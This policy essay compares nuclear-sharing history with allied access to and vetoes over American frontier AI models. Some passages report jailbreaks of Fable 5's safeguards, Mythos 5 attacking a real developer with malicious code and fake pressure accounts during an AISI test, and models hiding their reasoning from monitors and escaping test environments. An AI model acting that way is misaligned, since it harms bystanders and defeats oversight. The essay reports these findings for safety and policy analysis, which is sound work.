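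In exchange, Britain got cooperation in nine technical areas, as far as American law allowed. One was the design of natural-uranium reactors, which can also make plutonium. Lovett described the exchange as "heavily loaded in our favor", and Arneson later acknowledged that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted. The commercial clause lapsed too. Churchill accused Attlee's government of trading away military rights to recover commercial ones, which Attlee denied. Eight days later Churchill told the House that the clause had never stopped Britain from doing industrial research with its own resources, so even by his account Britain gained little from its lapse. The Marshall money was probably worth far more to Britain than anything in the arrangement.

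The veto was easy to remove because no legislature had ever approved it. Two leaders had agreed to it in private, and State Department lawyers advised that a modus vivendi did not need the Senate's approval either, so officials could end the veto in a committee minute. Britain could no longer rely on its scientists' work to protect the veto, since by 1948 the Americans were building bombs without them. Its uranium stockpile gave Britain some leverage, but Britain could trade it away only once. A country that supplies something continuously, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines, is better able to defend a right year after year.

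Attlee tried to recover part of the promise in December 1950, after Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using the bomb in the Korean War. Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950) notes that Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, because writing it down would not make a man's word any better.

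Truman's advisers had recommended making no commitment that would restrict the United States. The day after he made the promise, they drafted a weaker public statement, which said only that he hoped to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British deleted it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

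### What Britain's own bomb bought

Attlee's government had secretly decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. The Americans learned of the program in 1948 but neither reduced nor expanded the exchange, according to the Combined Policy Committee's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948). Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, a month before the hydrogen bomb test had made American leaders more interested in pooling science with their allies.

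In July 1958 Congress amended the law to let the president share weapons data with some allies. The U.S. Code's *International cooperation* requires the other country to make "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence and to have already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified at the time. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the day after the amendment. Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1959), they exchange information on atomic weapons, defence plans, training, enemy capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors.

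The law still did not let the United States hand over complete weapons, as Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the Commons that month, so Britain had to manufacture its own. American designs made that much easier. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, says that from 1958 the Americans gave Britain detailed drawings and specifications for many of their most modern hydrogen bombs. It argues that Britain got this help partly by exaggerating its early progress. It adds that Britain had wanted a hydrogen bomb to influence American nuclear policy, but the United States ended up with a good deal of power over British policy.

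British access continued to depend on British progress. *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (1987), a British government paper, reports that the United States withdrew its help on everything except basic technology when Britain stopped testing for several years from the mid-1960s. Help returned after Britain resumed testing. According to the paper, Britain gained access to the nuclear secrets of the American Trident system because it had tested advanced warheads and completed a warhead called Chevaline on its own.

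This history counts against Leicht's view that there is little point in an AI program that trails the leader. British bombs persuaded Congress to reopen the exchange even though they were less advanced than American ones. But this took Britain more than a decade, and it already had many of the scientists it needed. A similar law for AI might offer American model secrets to allies that had made substantial progress themselves. No such law exists, and American companies have little commercial reason to support one.

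The Mutual Defence Agreement gives Britain no say in how the United States uses its weapons, but it has lasted 68 years. In July 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date on transfers of nuclear material and equipment, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* explains that Congress had to approve the change, while either house of Parliament could object.

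### Polaris and the supreme national interest

By 1960 Britain had warheads but was struggling to build a missile to carry them. It cancelled its own rocket, Blue Streak, and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers. The Americans then decided to cancel Skybolt. Macmillan met President Kennedy at Nassau in December 1962, and Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. Britain would build the submarines and the warheads.

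Washington wanted these forces inside NATO. According to the text published by CVCE, a European history archive, Macmillan agreed, except where his government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Britain alone makes that judgment, so the prime minister has the final decision. The Spectator (1962) complained a week later that people in Britain and America were already reading the deal in opposite ways. No British government has invoked the exception.

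Britain and the United States signed the Polaris Sales Agreement in April 1963. Britain paid what the US Navy paid for each missile, plus 5 percent toward development. In 1982 they extended the agreement to Trident II, which Britain still uses. This time Britain contributed a fixed sum equivalent to $116 million to research and development, according to the treaty text from the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1983). The United States spent billions to develop the missile. Britain paid a far smaller share of Trident II's development cost than it later paid of the F-35's, and it got more control.

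Britain gave up a veto over the American bomb and later got nuclear weapons that its submarines can fire without any American code. The United States cannot physically prevent a launch. But the submarines draw their missiles from a stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia, so a long break in cooperation would eventually leave Britain without a working force. This is a good exchange for a government mainly worried about its own defence, but not much help to one worried about what the Americans might do.

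### Dual keys and electronic locks

Other allies could not build warheads, so in the late 1950s the United States began to station its own with them. Britain also took part, hosting 60 Thor missiles that could reach the Soviet Union. A British officer's key started the launch, an American officer's key armed the warhead, and neither key was any use without the other. Italy and Turkey hosted Jupiter missiles on similar terms. This arrangement, known as dual key, gave each side a physical veto.

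The American half of the arrangement was sometimes weak for other weapons. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found allied aircraft ready for take-off with American bombs on board, and little to stop the pilots from leaving except an American guard with a rifle. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered special locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons in Europe. A locked weapon won't work until someone enters the right code, and only the Americans have the codes. The locks protected against theft and against an ally acting alone, but they gave the allies no new control. An ally could still keep its own aircraft on the ground, but it had no lock of its own on American weapons.

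The host's key also gave it no say over whether the weapons stayed. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and he did not tell the Turkish government.

In the 1980s, when the United States was about to station cruise missiles at British bases, Britain could have had a dual key, a physical veto over their launch, if it had paid for the missiles and launchers. Margaret Thatcher's government decided that the money was better spent elsewhere. It relied instead on an understanding from the early 1950s that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". Critics pointed out that Truman had withdrawn a similar promise in 1950.

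### The fleet that never sailed

The Multilateral Force was the most ambitious attempt to give allies a share of nuclear control. Washington worried that West Germany would eventually want its own bomb, and hoped that part-ownership of a NATO force would satisfy it. American officials first considered submarines, but by 1963 they were proposing 25 surface ships, each with eight Polaris missiles and a crew drawn from at least three countries. The force would have cost about $5 billion over ten years, with the United States and West Germany each paying up to about 40 percent and Italy, Britain and smaller members covering the rest.

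The governments never settled who could order a missile launch. In the version Washington favoured, the United States and the other main participants would all have had to agree. West Germany would therefore have paid up to $2 billion for the right to block 200 missiles, while the United States kept thousands of other nuclear weapons that it could use on its own. Some German politicians hoped for majority voting later, which would have removed the American veto, but Congress was unlikely to accept that.

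The plan had little support outside Washington and Bonn. France refused to join. Britain already had Polaris and did not want to pay for a second force, so in 1964 it proposed an alternative. The Soviet Union said the plan would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons, and its objection held up a treaty against their spread. An American destroyer sailed with a crew from seven countries to show that the idea could work at sea, and the crew managed well enough. President Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964, and the plan lapsed over the next two years.

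A joint AI program could have the same gap. Allies might pay a large share of one model's cost and win a veto over its release, while American companies kept releasing their own models. MacAskill's proposed ban on frontier training outside the joint project would close this gap.

### Consultation in the Nuclear Planning Group

NATO replaced the failed fleet with the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee set up in December 1966 where defence ministers discuss nuclear weapons, plans and policy. All members except France now belong to it. Ministers from countries without nuclear weapons began to see American studies of targets and of what the weapons would do to their own territory, but they did not get a vote on whether an American president could use the weapons. The United States had promised in 1962 to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons, but only if time and circumstances allowed.

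Sceptics have plenty of evidence that such consultation is worthless, including three occasions when the United States gave its allies no warning. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, it put its forces around the world on higher nuclear alert without consulting even the allies that hosted American bases. In 1978 President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, a weapon for use against tanks, after the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had taken political risks at home to support it. At Reykjavik in 1986 President Reagan discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, although Britain's entire future deterrent depended on buying such missiles.

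The case for consultation rests on decisions that NATO makes slowly. Britain and West Germany drafted much of the alliance's first guidelines, adopted in 1969, on when it might use nuclear weapons. In 1979 NATO decided to place 572 new American missiles in Europe, and the Europeans insisted on offering the Soviet Union arms talks at the same time. West Germany also refused to be the only country on the European mainland to host the missiles. In 1989 Chancellor Helmut Kohl resisted a new short-range missile, which would have landed mostly on German soil, and Washington postponed and then cancelled it.

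Even this evidence is mixed, because Germany was also the host. Besides being consulted, Kohl could refuse to have the missile in Germany, where it would have been most useful. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for building it. The 1969 guidelines are a better test of consultation alone, but nobody can know whether a president would have followed them in a crisis.

The allies have had most influence over rules and deployments that took years to settle, and almost none over decisions a president made in a day. For AI, that favours seeking a say in how companies test models and what would count as too dangerous to release, well before anyone has to decide about a particular model.

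### What host countries can refuse

The United States keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs in Europe, at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and it may have returned some to Britain. American troops guard them and the American president controls the codes. Most of the host countries provide aircraft and pilots to drop the bombs in a war, and several have bought the F-35 for this.

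NATO says that a NATO nuclear mission needs the explicit political approval of its Nuclear Planning Group, as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The group works by consensus, like the rest of NATO, so one member could in theory hold up a mission. But a president who met resistance could act outside NATO, using an American submarine or a bomber from the United States.

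A host's own power to refuse is more secure. A host can order its pilots not to fly, deny the use of its bases or ask the United States to remove its bombs. Canada ended its air force's nuclear role in 1984, and the United States removed its last bombs from Greece in 2001. But such requests can fail. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2009 to seek the removal of the bombs there, but other allies objected, and the bombs remain.

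A refusal often moves the activity somewhere else instead of stopping it. In 1959 President de Gaulle would not let the United States store nuclear weapons in France without French control, so the Americans moved about 200 aircraft to Britain and West Germany. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their territory to attack Libya, so the bombers flew around them from bases in Britain, where Thatcher had agreed to the raid. In 2003 Turkey's parliament voted down an American plan to invade Iraq from the north, and the invasion went ahead from Kuwait. Each refusal made the operation slower or more expensive.

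A junior partner that refuses can also lose its ally's protection. New Zealand turned away an American destroyer in 1985 because the US Navy would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its treaty obligation to defend New Zealand the following year. New Zealand's parliament then wrote the ban on nuclear-armed ships into law, and it is still in force almost forty years later.

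| Kind of veto | Example | What the ally could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Britain under the Quebec Agreement, 1943–48 | On paper, any American use of the bomb against a third country | American pressure to give up the right |
| Physical | Thor missiles in Britain, 1958–63 | The launch of 60 missiles | Use of any other American weapon |
| Refusal to take part | New Zealand since 1985 | Visits by nuclear-armed ships to its ports | The same ships sailing anywhere else |

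In these cases the widest right was also the shortest-lived. Britain's right covered the whole American arsenal and lasted less than four and a half years, while New Zealand's covers only its own harbours and has outlasted seven American presidents. Japan's similarly narrow right to refuse transfers of the SM-3 Block IIA has lasted since 2006. A leader has less reason to try to end a right that constrains it little.

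A public treaty would make a legal veto over AI firmer than the one in the Quebec Agreement, because a later president could not drop it through an entry in a committee's minutes. Congress could still override it inside the United States, since under American law a newer statute prevails over an older treaty. The other country could then complain of a breach, but American companies would have to follow the statute. A dual key, like MacAskill's shared off switches, would not depend on Congress in this way.

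An ally that hosts data centers would have more power to delay a model that does not yet exist than to stop one already in use. If it shuts off a data center, another one elsewhere can run the model within hours, as long as the company has another copy of the weights. Closing an air base, by contrast, takes away the aircraft and bombs stored there. Training the next model is harder to move because it needs a very large amount of computing power in a few places, and companies have little to spare.

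## Can allies count on access to models and safety information?

Most allied governments would settle for less than a veto if they could use the best American models and learn what those models can do before someone uses one to attack an allied bank or power grid. In June 2026 the United States barred all foreigners, including its allies' citizens, from two of the most capable models then available. It lifted the ban after 18 days, but the episode is the best evidence so far of how much access allies can count on.

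### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. The company set up Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair their own systems before attackers caught up. By early June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

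Britain got access early through its AI Security Institute, which tested the model that month. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. British financial institutions were due to get access next, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The EU had a harder time getting access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to press for it, and Anthropic made an offer, but the two sides were still negotiating the conditions around the start of June, The Next Web reported.

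Washington already had some influence over who could join. In April the White House opposed a plan to expand the project to about 120 organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in the newsletter article *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times listed 14 of those countries, including Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, India and several EU members, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

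Anthropic had looked for organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Neither money nor membership of Pax Silica explains the list well. Canada was on it without having joined Pax Silica, and the list, which may be incomplete, does not name the United Arab Emirates despite that country's promised investments.

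### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on sale to the public. Some of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block any that looks like help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), AISI, the US government and several private groups had spent the weeks before the launch trying to get round the safeguards, which is called jailbreaking.

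Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. In a launch-day post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he said the team had a working jailbreak of Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. Davies called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon found another method, and their report reached the US government.

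On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use its Fable or Mythos models, whether in Tokyo or in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration. Ball was astonished that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China also wanted to ban Britain from the best American models.

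Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get a license for particular exports. The department does not have to publish these letters or consult anyone first. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its interim-control power before.

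The legal case had weak points. Foreign customers of Fable 5 receive only its answers over the internet, not a copy of the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. Concern about Chinese and Russian spies also does not obviously justify a rule that covers every Canadian. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

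None of this helped allied users at the time. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic complied that evening. Because the department withdrew the order within three weeks, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and agreed that Anthropic could deploy it, but this approval did not protect Anthropic from the order.

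### The terms of the reversal

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick lifted them for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to a new letter. The annex named more than 100 organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Their foreign employees could also use the model, so a French engineer at one of these organisations regained access while the French government did not.

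On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed. In the letter of 26 June he had also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

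According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company will give designated government partners early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before releasing it. Anthropic will also lend them technical staff and computing power, and tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. It has trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the classifier also refuses more harmless requests.

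Anthropic still thought the government had overreacted. It tested weaker models already on the market, including China's Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found using Fable 5. If that is right, the order cut off every ally over a danger that largely existed already.

Anthropic made its commitments only to the US government, which will know more about the next model before its release. Allied governments are using these models again, but only for as long as the Commerce Department allows.

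### Europe's wait

The EU received its offer of Mythos in early June and lost it within days. At the G7 summit in Évian that month, officials discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most capable models. European leaders also met Dario Amodei and other AI executives there, but nothing conclusive came of it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

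The argument continued at NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European allies were tired of waiting while Washington decided who could use the models. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt because every capability available to its adversaries was also available to its members. However, the official agenda barely covered the issue.

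Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign partners because Anthropic was still working out with the government which of them could have it. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that ENISA could not use that version. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, so ENISA is two releases behind unless it has received a newer version since September.

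ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, an EU spokesman told AFP in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). An ally that deals with several American companies can use one company's models when it can't get another's. This gives it some protection if a company decides to withhold access, but not if the Commerce Department does, because the department could write to OpenAI as well.

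### The White House's trusted partners

Since June the United States has also had a more general, voluntary system for controlling early access. An executive order of 2 June asks AI companies to give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, helps set the classified standard for which models are covered and then decides which ones meet it.

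Nobody outside the government can see that standard, and there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that an American standards agency publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that even American companies were unsure how the list worked.

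Secrecy makes it hard for an ally to earn a place on the White House's list of trusted partners, because the ally does not know what to offer. The Pax Silica Declaration also mentions "trusted partners", but nothing public links that phrase to the list.

Such lists may now matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. During the pause, governments will have to be on a list to get Anthropic's newest model.

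### Four kinds of access

Governments often ask for "access" without specifying what they want to do with it. A ministry can't learn what a model could do without its safeguards just by buying it, and it learns little about how soon the next model will arrive from testing a finished one.

| Kind of access | What it is for | What allies have in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Doing ordinary work | The same as any paying customer, until Washington or the company stops it |
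| Early or restricted use | Repairing software before attackers get similar models | Mythos 5 for ENISA and some of the organisations in Anthropic's June plan |
| Testing before release | Finding dangers while there is still time to fix them | Britain, for some models, when a company invites it |
| Knowledge of training methods and internal risk evidence | Judging how fast AI is improving and how well a company controls it | Very little on the public record |

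The Genesis Mission does not fill these gaps. The EU's legal right to evaluate models might fill some, but the AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission would probably struggle to demand access to one that Anthropic had never offered there.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI has had deeper access to the American companies than any other allied body is known to have had. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. A year later, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both are voluntary and have no legal force.

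In 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview, Fable 5's safeguards and then Mythos 5. It has had to revise its forecasts because of its results. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities, measured by the length of task a model can complete, were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A later version of Mythos became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks. Governments with no access of their own can use these findings. AISI says it also signed an agreement in May 2026 to share research with Australia's institute.

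Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts to break into two simulated company networks. It found a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI later replayed the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

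Few outsiders could have learned this, because AISI had access to the model with its hacking safeguards switched off. Ordinary users of Fable 5 would be much less likely to see such behaviour. The incident also reflects badly on AISI, which had left the test connected to the internet. AISI found no sign that anyone had been harmed.

Testers often look for signs of trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI concluded that no other monitoring method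 can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Companies often show customers only a summary of that reasoning, so an institute that wants to study it usually needs the company's cooperation.

AISI is a research body, not a regulator, so it cannot demand a model, fine a company or delay a release. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it did not give AISI the model to test beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

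RUSI observes that companies are reluctant to open up to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. They may let AISI in partly because it lacks power and its findings cannot lead directly to a fine, but that lack of power also makes AISI easy to leave out.

### What METR saw and could not publish

METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has seen some of Anthropic's internal evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Any government planning for dangerous AI needs to know this, because an ability that would have taken a year to arrive at the old pace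 should now arrive in about six months.

Readers have to take much of the estimate on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company argued that publishing it could help other developers speed up too, which is a reasonable concern. But METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An allied ministry that relied on that report would have planned for slower progress than METR found.

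An earlier METR review also found the private evidence less reassuring than the public evidence. In October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. However, examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

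METR has no legal right to see any of this. Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and METR cannot pass withheld evidence to the British or Japanese governments. A government institute could in principle see more, because officials can read secret documents without publishing them, so companies have less to fear from sharing them. But Britain's memoranda do not require any company to hand over such evidence, and no other ally is known to have a firmer right to it.

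### Expertise or money?

The case for offering expertise is that it seems to have given Britain a cheap contribution of the kind Nash's rule rewards. AISI costs around £66 million a year, less than a hundredth of what Japanese lenders had approved for American projects by the end of September. AISI was trying to break Fable 5's safeguards weeks before the model's public release, while Japan's loans came with no access to models.

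Testing also benefits the companies, which would rather learn of a jailbreak from AISI than from a criminal. Britain also recovered quickly from the June order. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, nearly seven weeks before the EU confirmed that ENISA had it.

Some of that advantage may come from Britain's membership in the Five Eyes rather than its expertise, since Americans may find a member easier to trust. Canada and Australia are also members, but neither is known to have done comparable testing, so membership alone does not seem to be enough.

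The events of 2026 also show that expertise does little to protect an ally's access. Lutnick's order made no exception for AISI. Chatham House points out that restricting foreign access also shuts out allied safety institutes, leaving everyone with less evidence in a shared crisis. If the Wall Street Journal was right that Amazon's report prompted the order, a private American company had more effect on Fable 5 than Britain's official testers, who had announced their own jailbreak three days earlier.

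Britain's AISI is also becoming easier to replace. The US Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Anthropic has promised American officials the early access, staff and computing power that testers need. A second opinion from AISI is still useful, especially to people who don't trust an American government to judge American companies. But Anthropic may value that opinion less than it did in 2024, when there were few official testers.

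A tester that publishes unwelcome results also risks losing access. No public evidence links AISI's July test to Anthropic's refusal to submit Mythos 5.1, and AISI has since tested newer Claude models in its replay of the incident, though some of them may have been on public sale. But any institute that depends on invitations has reason to consider how companies will react to what it publishes.

Money can buy more lasting access in the form of chips. The advanced chips that the Emirates have received would keep working if Washington stopped the next shipment, and their owners could run openly published models on them. But the Emirates have not bought any insight into how Anthropic or OpenAI trains its models, or what those companies know about the dangers.

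Written guarantees might make allies' access more durable. Leicht expects companies to defend their allied customers, and Anthropic fought the order in June. It got the models restored within three weeks, but Washington decided who got access back first and chose Americans. A University of Surrey paper on the episode recommends guarantees between governments instead of commercial contracts, which would at least bind the government that gave the order. Yet such a guarantee could lapse, as the Quebec Agreement did, and none of the agreements Washington has signed since 2025 contains one.

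Britain got past the McMahon Act by building its own bombs, which is a less reassuring precedent. AISI knows how to test models but not how to build the best ones, and its knowledge would quickly become outdated if companies stopped sending it new models. RUSI reports that a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model.

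## Could a shared power to stop an AI system work?

British testers had broken through Fable 5's safeguards by the day Anthropic put the model on sale, but they had no power to delay the release. A safety veto would give an allied government that power. William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal for Forethought includes a plan to make such a veto physically enforceable. Every founding country would have access to the off switches, the data centers would be spread across several countries, and no country could unlock the model weights alone. For the veto to work, the members would first have to agree on what it covers and who may use it.

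### Which decisions to cover

An ally might want to stop a training run, the release of a model, the publication of its weights or its use by armed forces. A late objection is worth more in some of these cases than in others:

| Decision | Can a later stop undo it? | What an ally could physically withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Yes, though the money already spent is lost | Chips, electricity or a site |
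| Releasing a model on the company's servers | Mostly, since the company can shut off access | Its own data centers |
| Publishing the weights | No | Its part of the key, if the weights are still locked |
| Military use | Only for future operations | Almost nothing once the armed forces have a copy |

Publishing a model's weights is the easiest decision to put under a veto, because nobody can recall them once they have been downloaded, and a month's delay does little harm. MacAskill would require allies' consent to publish weights or deploy a model, but not to start a training run.

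*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes checkpoints before public release for a project run by the US government alone, but they would also suit an allied one. The project's board would have to approve each model by a supermajority before training, after the main stage of training, before staff use the model in their own work, and before the model gets access to new systems such as the internet. The checkpoint on staff use matters because companies put new models to work on research before they sell them. A dangerous model might therefore help build its successor for months before a veto over public release applied.

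Military use is the hardest for a shared stop power to cover. MacAskill's draft treaty promises well-behaved countries that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but its list of decisions that need allied consent does not mention armed forces. Armed forces would run the model on secret networks, where an ally could not see whether they were respecting a veto.

### Who may call a stop, and on what evidence

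If six of nine founders must agree to go ahead, any four can block the decision, even by failing to answer. If six must instead agree to stop, those four cannot force a stop on their own. The default therefore matters as much as the number of votes required.

Hastings-Woodhouse puts the burden on developers, who would have to present a safety case at each checkpoint, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. An American president would see this as a rule that let allies halt the program indefinitely by remaining unconvinced. Washington would probably insist on a deadline after which silence counts as consent, as in NATO.

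Nine governments cannot confer quickly enough in an emergency, such as a model trying to escape during training. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run by telling one duty officer. The officer would have no contact with the model, so it could not manipulate them. The staff member would have to justify the stop within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. The risk is that an employee who wants the project to fail could use this power to sabotage it. An allied program could give its partners a share of the power by employing their engineers, without asking any government to vote.

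Allied governments would also need the evidence that American leaders see, which they do not get at present. Even METR could not publish much of what Anthropic showed it. A government that has to vote on a model after reading only the company's public report will either approve everything or object on suspicion.

### Off switches and foreign sites

MacAskill wants physical safeguards because the United States could ignore a vote once it had a powerful enough system. Under his proposal, the leaders of all nine founding countries could use the off switches, and half the computing power would be outside the United States.

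Taken literally, the proposal would give each ally more power through the switches than through the voting rules. New Zealand could turn off the machines alone, while blocking a release by vote takes four founders. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. A footnote in Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another edition of the proposal, offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed the founders' shares of equity, the average ally would have less than 3 percent of the chips, and the United States would still have its 78 percent even if all eight allies destroyed theirs.

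A remote switch also conflicts with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends cutting the data centers off from outside networks to keep spies out, which rules out remote shutdown. Even the president would have to send the order through a designated person in the project. An ally would need an officer on site, like the British officers who held one of the two keys to the Thor missiles. But those missiles were in Britain, whereas American guards would control access to a data center in Texas.

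Cutting the electricity is the simplest way to stop a data center, and others can verify it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests measuring the site's power draw, checking its backup generators and perhaps taking thermal images. Unplugging a whole building would also cut off any bank or hospital whose computers share it, so the AI chips should be housed separately.

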